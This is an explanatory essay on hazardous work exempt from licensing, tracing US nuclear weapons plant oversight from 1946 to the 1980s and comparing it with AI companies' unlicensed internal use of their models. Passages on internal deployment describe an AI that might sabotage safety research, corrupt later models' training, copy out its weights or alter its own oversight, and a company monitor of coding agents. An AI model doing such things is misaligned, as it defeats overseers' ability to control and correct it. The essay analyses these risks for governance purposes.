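# Safety Oversight of Hazardous Work Exempt from Licensing: Nuclear Weapons Sites and Internal AI Use

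## Why some hazardous work needs no licence

A licence is permission that an operator must get from a regulator before building or running something. The regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. In Britain, scrap metal dealers, alcohol sellers and electricity suppliers need one, as does anyone who wants to run a nuclear power station in the United States. Most safety law relies on licences or similar checks at a publicly visible moment, such as when a plant opens or a product is sold. Exempt work needs no licence, even though the same hazard would require one in other hands or at another stage. Some exemptions are explicit in a statute, while others exist because the people who wrote the statute never thought of the work.

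The US nuclear weapons complex is the classic case of hazardous work that needs no licence. It comprises the government's sites for designing, making and dismantling nuclear weapons and storing the waste, and contractors run most of it. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, produced 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years without the licence that a utility needs for a reactor that makes electricity. A much newer case is AI companies' internal use of the systems they build, which also needs no licence. These companies use their most capable systems weeks or months before the public can, and may never release some of them.

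A large difference between the two cases is that the weapons complex belongs to a government, which answers to a legislature, while AI developers are private companies. Congress authorises money for the weapons complex and can call in the officials responsible. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history, describes a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives that oversaw atomic affairs until 1977, partly in secret session. When an AI company's released product misbehaves, users and journalists notice, and the company often fixes it. They can't apply that pressure to internal use they don't see, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that private actors can make consequential decisions there with no outside accountability. Private ownership limits Congress in one way, since it has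 no AI company of its own to reorganise, but legislatures routinely bind private companies by law, and private ownership is often the reason for requiring a licence.

### What a licence does, and why it waits for an event

The Scottish Government's *Guidance on instructing Counsel*, a manual for officials who prepare bills, defines licensing as making an otherwise lawful activity unlawful unless the person doing it holds a licence and keeps to its terms. Scott's *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance* describes a typical scheme. An operator applies, and the government decides whether to admit it. The licence sets conditions for that particular operator, much as a contract would. The regulator then monitors the operator, often by requiring it to report. If the failures are serious enough, the regulator can revoke the licence, which closes the business where nobody may work without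 one. *Apply for a licence*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that the authority can refuse, revoke or restrict a licence in the interest of safety, on 28 days' notice.

OECD's *Managing Risks and Incentivizing Growth* (2025), a set of draft principles from the intergovernmental economic organisation, presents licences as a way to reduce risks before a business starts its activities. Scott adds a more modest purpose, finding out who is doing what, and where. Inspectors can't visit a restaurant kitchen they have never heard of. A government that wants only this information can use registration, under which the operator puts its name on a list and the authority has little or no discretion to refuse. It can also ask for notification, under which the operator tells the regulator what it plans to do. In both cases, someone still has to decide which activities trigger the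 duty to register or notify.

Licensing laws prefer visible events largely because working without a licence is almost always a crime. As the Scottish Government's manual points out, the statute must therefore define the activity clearly enough to support a prosecution. A court can more easily establish that a plant opened or a shop sold something than that a research project gradually became important.

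Another reason concerns the hazard itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does is likely to make it suddenly riskier, so it makes sense to examine and regulate the drug itself. A bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight through a failure in its own processes, so US law regulates many financial institutions as firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, looks more like banking. They would regulate developers that spend above a threshold, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a threshold would apply whether or not a developer had released anything. It doesn't determine how strict the rules should be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that question open.

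The law can let regulators oversee a company's work before a product comes out. Kwon and Casper note that drug firms send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, keeps inspectors on site. In both industries, legislators chose an early event as the starting point for oversight and gave a regulator access at that stage.

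### Three reasons for an exemption

Some hazardous work needs no licence because the state does it itself, because someone believes secrecy requires the exemption, or because the law was written to regulate products and the work doesn't produce any.

State ownership is the most respectable of these reasons. Under the Scottish Government's manual, officials are expected to ask routinely whether a public authority should need a licence for something that is part of its own functions. Scott observes that many European governments issued licences when they sold off their electricity, gas and telephone companies, to keep some control over them. If licences substitute for ownership, a government has little need to license what it still owns. Congress seems to have reasoned this way in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required licences for private nuclear plants but set up no such scheme for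 defence plants.

The argument is incomplete because ownership gives the government control over a plant but doesn't provide independent review of its risks. The agency that decides how much risk is acceptable also needs the plutonium. And the state "did the work itself" only in a loose sense, since corporations such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated the plants under contract. The same corporation might need a licence for its own reactor but not for one it ran for the government.

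Secrecy supports an exemption in two ways. It gives a reason to keep outsiders away from the work, and in the nuclear case it also gave a reason for the state to own the work. Offenhauer traces the appeal of government ownership after 1946 partly to the fear that private possession would put military secrets at risk. Licensing is hard to combine with secrecy because the public can ask for hearings and comment on proposed standards. But the need for secrecy only affects who should oversee the work, and doesn't show that nobody should. People with security clearances can inspect a secret plant, and the joint committee of Congress handled atomic secrets for three decades.

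A law written for products may exempt hazardous work without anyone having decided that it should, because its duties attach to a sale or release that never happens. Kwon and Casper find that AI regulation has inherited three assumptions from product markets: that development and deployment happen at different times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. A developer's internal use of its own AI system can break all three. Staff may try the system as an experiment, come to rely on it and widen its permissions month by month, without any single day on which it was deployed. The AI statutes of 2025 and 2026 mention internal use but still tie several of their main duties to release.

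Even a government willing to impose strict controls may impose them at the point of release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the control is strong, but it doesn't cover systems that stay inside the company.

Weapons plants are exempt from licensing because of state ownership and secrecy, while internal AI use is exempt mainly because the relevant laws were written for products. AI companies have secrets too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a developer in a close race may hold back both its best systems and information about them so that competitors can't benefit. As far as the record shows, no legislature exempted AI companies for this reason, but commercial secrecy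 makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the exemption covers.

Organisations that need no licence for their hazardous work usually regulate themselves, setting their own safety rules and judging whether they have kept them. This can involve real effort. OpenAI, for example, built a system to check its internal coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out software tasks on their own. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system reads each session after it ends, looks for conduct that goes against the user's intent or the company's security rules, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. But OpenAI wrote the rules and built the checker on one of its own models.

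The usual worry is that developers will not keep to their own rules when those rules become inconvenient. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their own safety promises, or finding ways around them, within two years, and says that no outside standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for such a standard, so its wording deserves some caution.

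External oversight is the examination of an organisation's safety by people it neither appoints nor pays, whether or not they can give it orders. The definition is meant to include both an inspector who can close a site and a committee that can only write reports.

### What goes on inside an AI company

Internal deployment means that a company uses an AI system it developed to perform tasks the company wants done, whether or not it ever releases the system. This use is distinct from developing the system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a released model as internally deployed if staff run it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get.

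Much of the work is programming. Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code by June 2026, Stan reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the AI share of internal code at about 90%, so the figure evidently depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

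Kwon and Casper describe AI systems that can read a company's private code, write to its experimental code, call on other AI systems and launch training runs, the long computations that produce or modify a model. These systems can also design experiments and analyse the results. Together, these permissions let an AI system help make the next one, and ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was describing its own work in those terms. In 2025, Stix and colleagues suggested that, without limits set in advance, a system might also have permission to change its own oversight mechanisms or its successor's. They had no public evidence that companies either allowed this or ruled it out.

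Internal versions of a model also often have fewer safeguards. Released models are trained to refuse dangerous requests and usually have filters too. Researchers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with whatever the user asks, and there are decent reasons for doing so. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its model Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI assistance helps people with virology protocols, and researchers would have learned little about the model's knowledge if it had refused to answer. The users are also known employees, rather than the strangers who use a public chatbot. Still, the least restricted version is used where outsiders have the least visibility.

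OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it about six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic did not at that point plan to sell it generally. A law that applied only after general release would have left that model uncovered indefinitely, even while Anthropic's own staff used it.

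The hazard from internal AI use is less familiar than radiation. Delaney and colleagues trace it to two sources, an AI system that acts harmfully on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. Either could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of later models, or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), putting the model beyond the developer's control. A malicious employee might also use an AI system to help develop a weapon. The likelihood of these harms remains much more disputed than the harm plutonium does to lungs, which is one reason to let someone outside the company examine how it uses AI.

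### Six powers an overseer may hold

"Oversight" can mean anything from a polite visit to a closure order. It helps to break it into separate powers:

- To see: to enter the site, read the records and question the staff.
- To set standards: to write the rules against which others will judge the work.
- To demand an answer: to make the operator respond to a finding, even if it may reject the finding.
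- To publish: to tell the public or the legislature what the overseer found, without needing the operator's consent.
- To punish: to fine or prosecute, or to ask a court to do so.
- To stop: to halt the activity by legal authority, as distinct from criticising it.

A licensing authority can hold all of these powers, so people tend to treat them as one. Other bodies can hold some without the rest. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the weapons sites. Offenhauer records that the board can issue subpoenas and hold public hearings, and that the secretary must answer its formal recommendations but need not accept them. The board cannot punish anyone or shut anything down.

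An outside evaluator may also see evidence that it cannot publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed internal evidence to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR was an invited evaluator, meaning an outside group that examines a company's systems with the company's consent and on agreed terms. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is more than they would know from a company's own summary.

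The power to stop internal AI use exists, but companies mostly exercise it over themselves. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee on how the company took down a popular internal system for further testing, even though this slowed its own work. Nobody outside the company had ordered it to. It is hard to judge from one case whether a company would do the same if the slowdown were much greater or a rival were closer.

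Of the six, the power to obtain information probably has to come first. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators may need to know a system's capabilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but they may have no authority to compel that information until they have shown that the law applies. Requiring developers to register solves part of this problem, because the regulator then knows which companies to ask, but it still doesn't know what those companies are running.

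## Weapons plants that regulated themselves, 1946 to 1983

The US Army built the first nuclear weapons plants during the Second World War, in secret and in less than three years, and nobody outside the project checked whether they were safe. The officers in charge passed on what little their scientists knew about radiation, relied on corporate contractors for ordinary industrial and chemical safety, and left much to the judgement of people on the sites. Offenhauer traces the weapons complex's self-regulation to these years. Offenhauer's history is the fullest account of what followed, but it was written under an agreement with the Safety Board, which had some interest in showing the old system at its worst. For the early years it draws heavily on Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of nuclear regulation up to 1962.

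### One commission for production and safety

After the war, Congress argued at length over whether soldiers or civilians should run the nuclear programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to civilians, and a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army in January 1947. Its main job was still to make weapons. The Act required a weapons division led by a military officer, and about 70 per cent of the commission's spending in its first 15 years went on weapons. Most commissioners came from law, business or management, and they relied on committees of scientists for technical advice.

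Section 12 of the Act made the same commission responsible for protecting people from this work. It could set whatever standards and instructions it thought "necessary or desirable to protect health" or to reduce the danger from explosions and other hazards. Congress did not specify how the commission should do this, who should check that the plants complied, or what should happen if they failed to. In practice the commission did all of it internally, much as the army had.

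In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could own reactors. Until then the government had held a virtual monopoly of the technology, according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress would let utilities own reactors only if the public kept some control over them, so it required licences. The new law, *Public Law 703* (1954), made it illegal to build or own a reactor without one. Applicants for commercial licences had to be equipped to meet the AEC's safety standards, agree to follow them, and give the commission the technical information it needed. A licence could last no more than 40 years. The people who operated a reactor's controls needed their own licences.

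The text of the statute makes the exemption of defence plants look deliberate, though Offenhauer describes their treatment as something Congress didn't take up. Section 110 provides that nobody needs a licence to process nuclear material, or to build or run a plant, "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The exemption didn't depend on the size of the hazard. The president did have to consent to weapons production at least once a year, but the section on consent doesn't mention safety. The exemption for the government's contractors still appears in *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

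### What licensing did to the civilian plants

For several years, licensing made little difference to how plants were reviewed. AEC staff reviewed civilian and weapons plants one at a time, without clear standards for either, and relied on what experts could agree on. The same experts often advised on both. For example, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of scientists that the AEC first assembled in late 1947, looked at both civilian and weapons reactors.

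In its *Proposed Study of the Reactor Hazard and Criteria Problem* (1959), the committee complained to the AEC's chairman, John McCone, that nobody had written down and agreed criteria for judging whether a reactor's design, construction and operation were adequate. Two months later a committee member, Dr McCullough, told a visiting group that the committee had no documented position on safety standards and did not yet feel able to endorse broad ones, according to the meeting record, *Meeting of the Sectional N-6 Committee with ACRS Members* (1960). Hardly any two reactors were alike, so the committee had judged each on its own, including the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the production reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina.

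Licensing gradually made this way of working untenable on the civilian side, because the AEC now had to give reasons for its decisions. Utilities that had spent heavily on a design wanted to know in advance what the commission would approve. When it approved a plant over local objections, it needed to justify the decision with more than the opinion of some scientists. During the 1960s it therefore wrote down its requirements, starting in 1962 with criteria for reactor sites, which were numerical where possible. It also worked on stricter standards for radiation exposure, pressure vessels and emergency cooling. It increasingly issued these as regulations with the force of law, and it could suspend the licence of an operator that broke them.

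Licensing also required people to review the applications. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulators from the people who ran its programmes, and put them under a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. Utilities had ordered only eight small power reactors before 1966 but had 52 on order by November of that year, and the commission had to hire more reviewers to keep up. The reviewers had no responsibility for producing plutonium, and their whole job was to decide whether someone else's plant was safe enough.

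The third change let outsiders watch. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which protected utilities from ruinous damages claims after an accident, also required a public hearing on every reactor application. From the same year, the safeguards committee had to review every application to build or run a nuclear power plant. Anyone could comment on a draft regulation, and the courts could review licensing decisions. For a while the hearings mostly helped the industry, because they drew friendly coverage and persuaded communities to accept a plant nearby. By the early 1970s opponents had learned to use the hearings to delay plants and raise their cost, which was a drawback of licensing.

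Licensing alone didn't make civilian reactors safe. *The cult of the atom*, a hostile history based on the AEC's internal papers, charges that by the late 1950s the commission was acquiring frightening data about the hazards but kept authorising larger and larger reactors, gambling that its scientists would find the answers in time. The AEC was also supposed to promote the industry it licensed. But a citizen who objected to the commission's decision about a power plant could at least read the application, speak at a hearing and go to court.

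### Why none of it happened at the weapons plants

Contractors didn't need a license to make plutonium for the government, so the AEC never had to say publicly what counted as safe enough. Its weapons staff wrote standards and collected them in a manual, but these were internal orders that the commission could change without telling anyone. An order bound a contractor only once it was written into the contract, which the AEC was slow to do. In the meantime, contractors relied on their own experience. Even after an order was in the contract, they tended to treat it as a goal to meet over time.

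The AEC set up an Operational Safety Division in 1959, bringing together its specialists in radiation protection, fire and industrial safety. Joseph DiNunno, later a member of the Safety Board, called this the government's first forceful attempt to bring safety expectations into its contractors' weapons production. The AEC had taken over the plants 12 years earlier, and it never had enough qualified people to inspect them properly.

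The AEC also had no way to punish its contractors without disrupting its own production. In theory it could cancel the contract of a company that ignored its safety orders, but it depended on the same few companies to meet its production goals. Unlike a regulator that closes a utility's reactor, the AEC would have missed its own targets if it had closed Hanford.

Public pressure didn't make up for the lack of outside regulation. Before the mid-1980s, the public worried mainly about fallout from open-air weapons tests. The 1963 treaty banning those tests largely ended that worry, and protesters moved on to power plants, where they could get a hearing. Secrecy helped keep them away from the weapons sites, but it doesn't fully explain their absence, since a safety rule about fire doors, for example, reveals little about how to build a bomb. The 1954 Act even let the president authorise the AEC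 to share secret health and safety data with a foreign government, while residents near the weapons plants had no similar way to get it.

### Advisers without a right to an answer

The AEC set up many advisory panels, some of them very good, but it didn't have to accept their recommendations or explain why it rejected any.

Radioactive waste is the clearest case. In 1948 a 12-member board on safety and industrial health warned that the AEC's way of disposing of waste, in tanks, in burial grounds and at sea, "if continued for decades, presents the gravest of problems". The board asked for more research and for responsibility for safety to be less spread out among managers. The AEC went on using tanks for decades. *Observations Concerning the Management of High-Level Radioactive Waste Material*, a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later described leaks at both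 Hanford and Savannah River. Another GAO report put the AEC's stock of high-level waste in June 1974 at about 81 million gallons, with 72 per cent of it at Hanford. The commission had already reduced the volume by turning some of the liquid into solids.

In 1966 the AEC asked the National Academy of Sciences to survey its research on waste. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission*, a chapter in the history of the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho, the academy's committee suggested starting again and putting waste-producing plants only where the geology was suitable. The report was not public until Senator Frank Church of Idaho, who called it suppressed, obtained it and published it in the *Congressional Record*. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, objected that the committee had gone beyond its brief. The committee had also visited neither Hanford nor the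 Idaho station before reporting, so the AEC had some reason to doubt its advice, but no good reason to keep it from the public.

The dispute over Hanford's N-reactor was about how to keep radioactive material from escaping in an accident. A containment building is a sealed shell strong enough to hold in radioactive gas under pressure. Confinement is weaker, and uses ventilation to draw the building's air through filters before releasing it. The safeguards committee had accepted confinement for the early military reactors, partly because they were remote. In *The Wahluke Slope* (1958), the committee advised McCone on whether to lift restrictions on farmland near Hanford, and thought that better confinement at the reactors would substantially reduce the danger to people living there. In December 1958 it also reviewed the containment proposed for a private power station at Indian Point, New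 York, and reported this to McCone in *Consolidated Edison Reactor* (1959).

For the new N-reactor, the committee went further and called a containment dome "essential" in case of a severe accident. The AEC finished the reactor in 1963 without one. In September 1965 the committee returned to Hanford, specifically to review a proposal to run the site's K-reactors at higher power. The agenda, in *Presentation to the advisory committee on reactor safeguards* (1965), also included progress on confinement studies for the production reactors.

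The Trumble report of 1966 called for major safety reforms in the weapons complex, and the government kept it from the public for 21 years. Offenhauer's account of it comes from congressional hearings in 1987, where witnesses wanted an overseer with real power and naturally picked the worst examples of advice that had led to no action.

Other cases turned out better. In 1960 the safeguards committee objected to the site for an AEC-owned research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which needed no licence. The committee wanted either a different site or gastight containment, and by July it was considering a new site, as it told McCone in *High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR)* (1960). The AEC may have found it easier to move a research reactor because no weapons schedule depended on it. Contractors sometimes responded to the committee's recommendations. In *Recommendations by Advisory Committee on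 Reactor Safeguards* (1955), a letter to the AEC's local office, Hanford's contractor comments on each recommendation in turn. But the public had no way of knowing what the committee had asked for or whether it had got it.

Plant workers were often no better informed. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) reports that a Senate committee's staff, looking mainly at 1947 to 1954, found that officials had decided not to tell workers about the hazards. Senator John Glenn, the committee's chairman, said the weapons programme had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous health risks and had done nothing to warn them.

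### Two fires at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium parts for warheads. Plutonium metal can catch fire by itself in air, so workers handled it in glove boxes, which are sealed enclosures with long gloves built into the sides. In September 1957, some of it ignited. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (Campbell, 2023) describes how the 1957 fire spread to the boxes' Plexiglas and gloves, then to the filters that cleaned the building's air. These filters were the plant's protection against a plutonium release, but they were flammable and of a type developed for chemical warfare.

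Firefighters put the fire out with hoses. Campbell estimates that it released between 4 and 25 grams of plutonium, and thinks it could have been much worse. By luck, the fire had damaged the ventilation, so little air moved through the building and most of the plutonium never reached the chimney. Trucks took the wreckage to the Idaho testing station. In an account published by Idaho National Laboratory, a worker there recalled receiving "their whole plant out here, lathes even". The station had been burying waste in trenches and had to start digging pits.

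In 1969 plutonium again caught fire in a glove box at Rocky Flats, and the fire spread through a plutonium manufacturing building. Offenhauer cites descriptions of the fire as "raging" and "nearly catastrophic", and reports that it increased workers' and nearby residents' exposure. Colorado's health department did not study the public's exposure from either fire until the 1990s, more than 30 years after the 1957 fire, according to the Colorado Virtual Library.

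Licensing might not have prevented the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, because the AEC had few written standards then and a reviewer could easily have passed the filters. The second large fire there, 12 years later, is harder to excuse. Between the fires, the commission was turning its experience with civilian reactors into published regulations, but no outside body could require it to show what it had changed at Rocky Flats.

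### The reform that left out the weapons plants

By the early 1970s many people in Congress thought the AEC was too close to the nuclear power industry to regulate it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained that it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and split up its work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for civilian safety, and opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules intact. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons complex and responsibility for its safety.

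Ribicoff's complaint applied at least as strongly to the weapons plants, because the government both regulated them and ran production. Congress did not change the arrangement, mainly because the pressure for reform had come from the civilian side, where licensing had given critics something to challenge. Ten years of hearings and lawsuits had taught the public a good deal about power reactors, but there had been no hearings on the weapons plants, so the plants had few organised critics and Congress had little criticism to answer.

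The split even left the weapons plants with less independent advice than before. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards went to the NRC and afterward dealt almost entirely with civilian plants. The NRC licensed a few government-owned facilities, but none that made weapons.

In 1977 Congress folded the new administration into the Department of Energy, which it had created to deal with the oil crisis. The department gave most of its attention to that crisis and kept the old system of internal orders. It often copied NRC standards into the orders, but it alone decided when to do so and whether its contractors had complied.

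An accident soon showed how much the oversight of commercial power plants and weapons plants had come to differ. On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted after a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC responded by placing resident inspectors at its licensed sites and requiring better training, emergency plans and records. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. The institute usually kept its findings private, but it worked alongside the NRC, which could close a plant.

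The Energy Department responded with a study by a committee under one of its own officials, John Crawford. The committee reported in 1981 that headquarters had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new standards. The department had no overall programme for applying the lessons of Three Mile Island, and its reactor sites had made only isolated fixes. It also lagged behind the commercial industry in setting clear requirements for choosing and training reactor operators. Years later, headquarters told Congress that it had been unaware of numerous accidents at the Savannah River reactors, some of them secret for as long as 31 years, as the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*.

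The Crawford report came at a bad time for slowing production. President Carter's last defence budget had called for more warheads, and President Reagan's budgets then doubled spending on the weapons programme. A Safety Board employee later explained that busy plants concentrate on production and put off maintenance, upgrades and scrap processing. Some utilities would probably have liked to do the same after 1979, but by then they had an NRC inspector on site.

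### The naval reactors, exempt and well run

The naval reactors programme, also part of the AEC's work, had the same kind of exemption from licensing but earned a very different reputation. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, it developed the reactors that drive American submarines and warships. NRC rules still exempt reactors in government vessels from needing a licence to hold their nuclear fuel.

The weapons plants lacked most of the practices that made up Rickover's discipline. His headquarters gave contractors detailed instructions, while the AEC tended to wait for its weapons contractors to tell it what to do. His operators trained rigorously. The programme wrote down its standards early and expected people to follow them, and the engineers who designed a system had a large say in its operating procedures. After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the utilities studied the navy and adopted many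 of its practices, including stricter record-keeping and precise rules on matters that had seemed minor.

Offenhauer calls the nuclear navy the most successful model in the history of the technology. This may be true, but part of the account comes from John Crawford, who spent ten years in the programme before he reviewed the Energy Department's reactors and later joined the Safety Board. People who worked under Rickover tend to admire the system, and outsiders can't easily check a military programme. Still, the civilians who copied the navy's system did so at some expense and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

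The civilian plants' experience suggests that others can adopt these habits, but those plants did so right after a frightening accident and under a regulator that could shut them down. The weapons complex faced neither pressure. It had the same model available within the AEC from the 1950s on, yet in 1981 Crawford still found that it had no proper requirements for training operators.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each programme was for. A submarine is useless if its reactor fails, and the crew live a few yards from it, so the navy could hardly separate safety from performance. At Hanford, a shutdown for repairs meant less plutonium that month, but the harm from carrying on might fall on a farmer across the river or appear in someone's lungs 20 years later. Rickover was also building a fairly narrow range of reactors from scratch, while the managers of the weapons complex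 had reactors, chemical plants, metal shops, waste tanks and bomb assembly lines, some left over from the war, and a different contractor at almost every site.

The programme also had Rickover himself, who ran it for more than 30 years and had little patience with contractors' excuses. Congress can order an agency to write procedures and train its operators, but it can't count on finding another Rickover. The weapons complex needed an arrangement that would work under ordinary managers with a production target to meet.

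## Courts, auditors and prosecutors reach the exempt sites, 1984 to 1992

Outsiders first won legal authority over the weapons plants because of their chemical waste. Making warheads takes a lot of ordinary metalwork, such as machining, electroplating and cleaning parts with solvents, and the waste is poisonous whether or not it is radioactive. In the 1970s Congress had passed pollution laws that bound federal agencies as well as companies. The Clean Water Act covered discharges into rivers, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) covered hazardous waste. RCRA required anyone who treated, stored or disposed of such waste to have a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from a state whose programme EPA had approved.

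A permit of this kind is effectively a licence. If RCRA applied to the weapons plants, then since the 1970s they had been subject to a form of licensing that no one enforced. The Energy Department maintained that RCRA didn't apply to them.

### Mercury at Oak Ridge

The test case was Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made weapons components. Documents made public in 1983 showed that the plant had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. That September, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) sued Energy Secretary Donald Hodel for breaking both laws.

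The dispute over RCRA was about two of its sections. One requires federal agencies to obey federal, state and local waste rules "in the same manner, and to the same extent" as anyone else. The other exempts activities that are subject to the Atomic Energy Act, except where applying RCRA is "not inconsistent with the requirements" of that Act. RCRA therefore applies to an atomic plant unless it conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act, and the parties disagreed about what counted as a conflict.

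The Energy Department compared the two laws as whole systems and found three clashes. RCRA let states issue permits, while the Atomic Energy Act gave them no such role at federal plants. Under RCRA, EPA and the states set the standards for waste, which the department thought was its own job. And RCRA gave officials and the public access to information that the Atomic Energy Act kept secret. The department argued that these clashes together exempted its plants from RCRA entirely. EPA wanted to compare the laws one rule at a time and drop only the RCRA rules that conflicted with a requirement of the Atomic Energy Act.

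In February 1984, the Department of Justice sided with EPA. Its *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded that the weapons plants generally had to comply with the act, including its permit requirements. The Department of Justice declined to count the Energy Department's internal orders as "requirements" of the Atomic Energy Act. Otherwise, the Energy Department could have escaped almost any outside waste rule by writing its own order on the same subject. A waste rule still would not apply if it conflicted with a direct command in the Atomic Energy Act, such as the restrictions on secret data. Nor would it apply if it stopped authorised work or clashed with an operating need unique to nuclear production, and a state couldn't use its permits to veto a plant over such a rule.

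Judge Robert Taylor ruled on the lawsuit, *LEAF v. Hodel*, on 13 April 1984. The department repeated in court that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from state regulation, gave it authority over its own waste and restricted the release of data. Taylor rejected all three arguments and held that the hazardous waste rules applied to Y-12. According to Offenhauer, the judge waived damages because of the plant's defence work and the department's stated commitment to clean up.

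RCRA weakened the secrecy argument because it already allowed the president to exempt a federal waste site if the "paramount interest" of the country required it. Congress had considered sensitive sites and chosen to deal with them one by one.

After the ruling, EPA and the states could demand permits from weapons plants and enforce the conditions. Private citizens could also sue, and the Sierra Club sued both the department and its contractor, Rockwell, over Rocky Flats. *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (Babcock, 1990) describes the case as a citizen's enforcement action. In 1986 Congress made clear that government-owned sites could go on the Superfund list of the country's most contaminated places. In May 1987 the department conceded that RCRA also covered the hazardous chemicals in "mixed" waste, which contains radioactive material too.

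RCRA's definition of waste, however, leaves out the main nuclear materials and the radioactive by-products of making them, so a state inspector could object to the solvent in a drum but not to the plutonium.

Compliance was also slow. GAO auditors reviewed nine weapons sites in 1986 and found that none had a final RCRA permit, more than two years after the ruling. Four were not fully complying with the Clean Water Act, which the department had never claimed to be exempt from.

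### Twenty-one audits and the uranium at Fernald

GAO had only two of the six powers, to see and to publish, but between 1979 and 1987 it produced 21 reports on safety, health and the environment in the weapons complex, many at the request of Senator John Glenn of Ohio.

A senior GAO official summarized the agency's findings for Glenn's committee in March 1987. Peach (1987), in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense*, reported contaminated groundwater at eight of the nine sites, often at hundreds to thousands of times the drinking water standard. At a few sites the contamination had spread off site into rivers and aquifers. GAO had also reviewed the safety analyses for eight operating facilities, which are meant to show that a plant is safe to run. The department had not approved some of them. Others barely compared the plant with any design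 criteria, and they used different assumptions about what a serious accident would involve.

The department eventually accepted some of GAO's advice. In 1981 GAO recommended a separate safety office reporting to the under secretary. The department disagreed at first, but set one up in September 1985. A report handed out at a House hearing in May 1986 described the previous office as "a toothless watchdog", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). GAO also wanted people outside the department to review the safety analyses. The department rejected this, replying that another layer of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances of the safe operations" of its plants. Peach found this hard to understand, since the department had called in outside experts itself when it was worried about the N-reactor at Hanford.

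Glenn had a plant in his own state to worry about. The Fernald works, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the weapons complex, and in 1984 the department disclosed that its ventilation system had released excessive amounts of uranium dust over three months. Glenn's hearings, which began in 1985, brought out a much longer history:

- Over three decades, more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley.
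- The plant could not document the whereabouts of another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride.
- About five million kilograms of radioactive and hazardous substances had gone into pits and swamps, from which they could seep into the groundwater.
- About 200,000 canisters and barrels held waste that nobody had precisely identified.

Congress heard these totals in the 1980s. The plant clearly had trouble tracking its own material, so the totals are more useful as a guide to scale than as measurements.

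The Energy Department's own documents contained an explanation. The department had considered closing Fernald in the 1970s and had stopped investing in it, so the equipment became obsolete. Production goals then rose in the early 1980s, and the plant's managers put output ahead of workers' safety and health. Critics of self-regulation had described this conflict of interest in general terms, and Peach could now cite the department's documents as evidence of it.

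### Reactors run harder than their emergency cooling allowed

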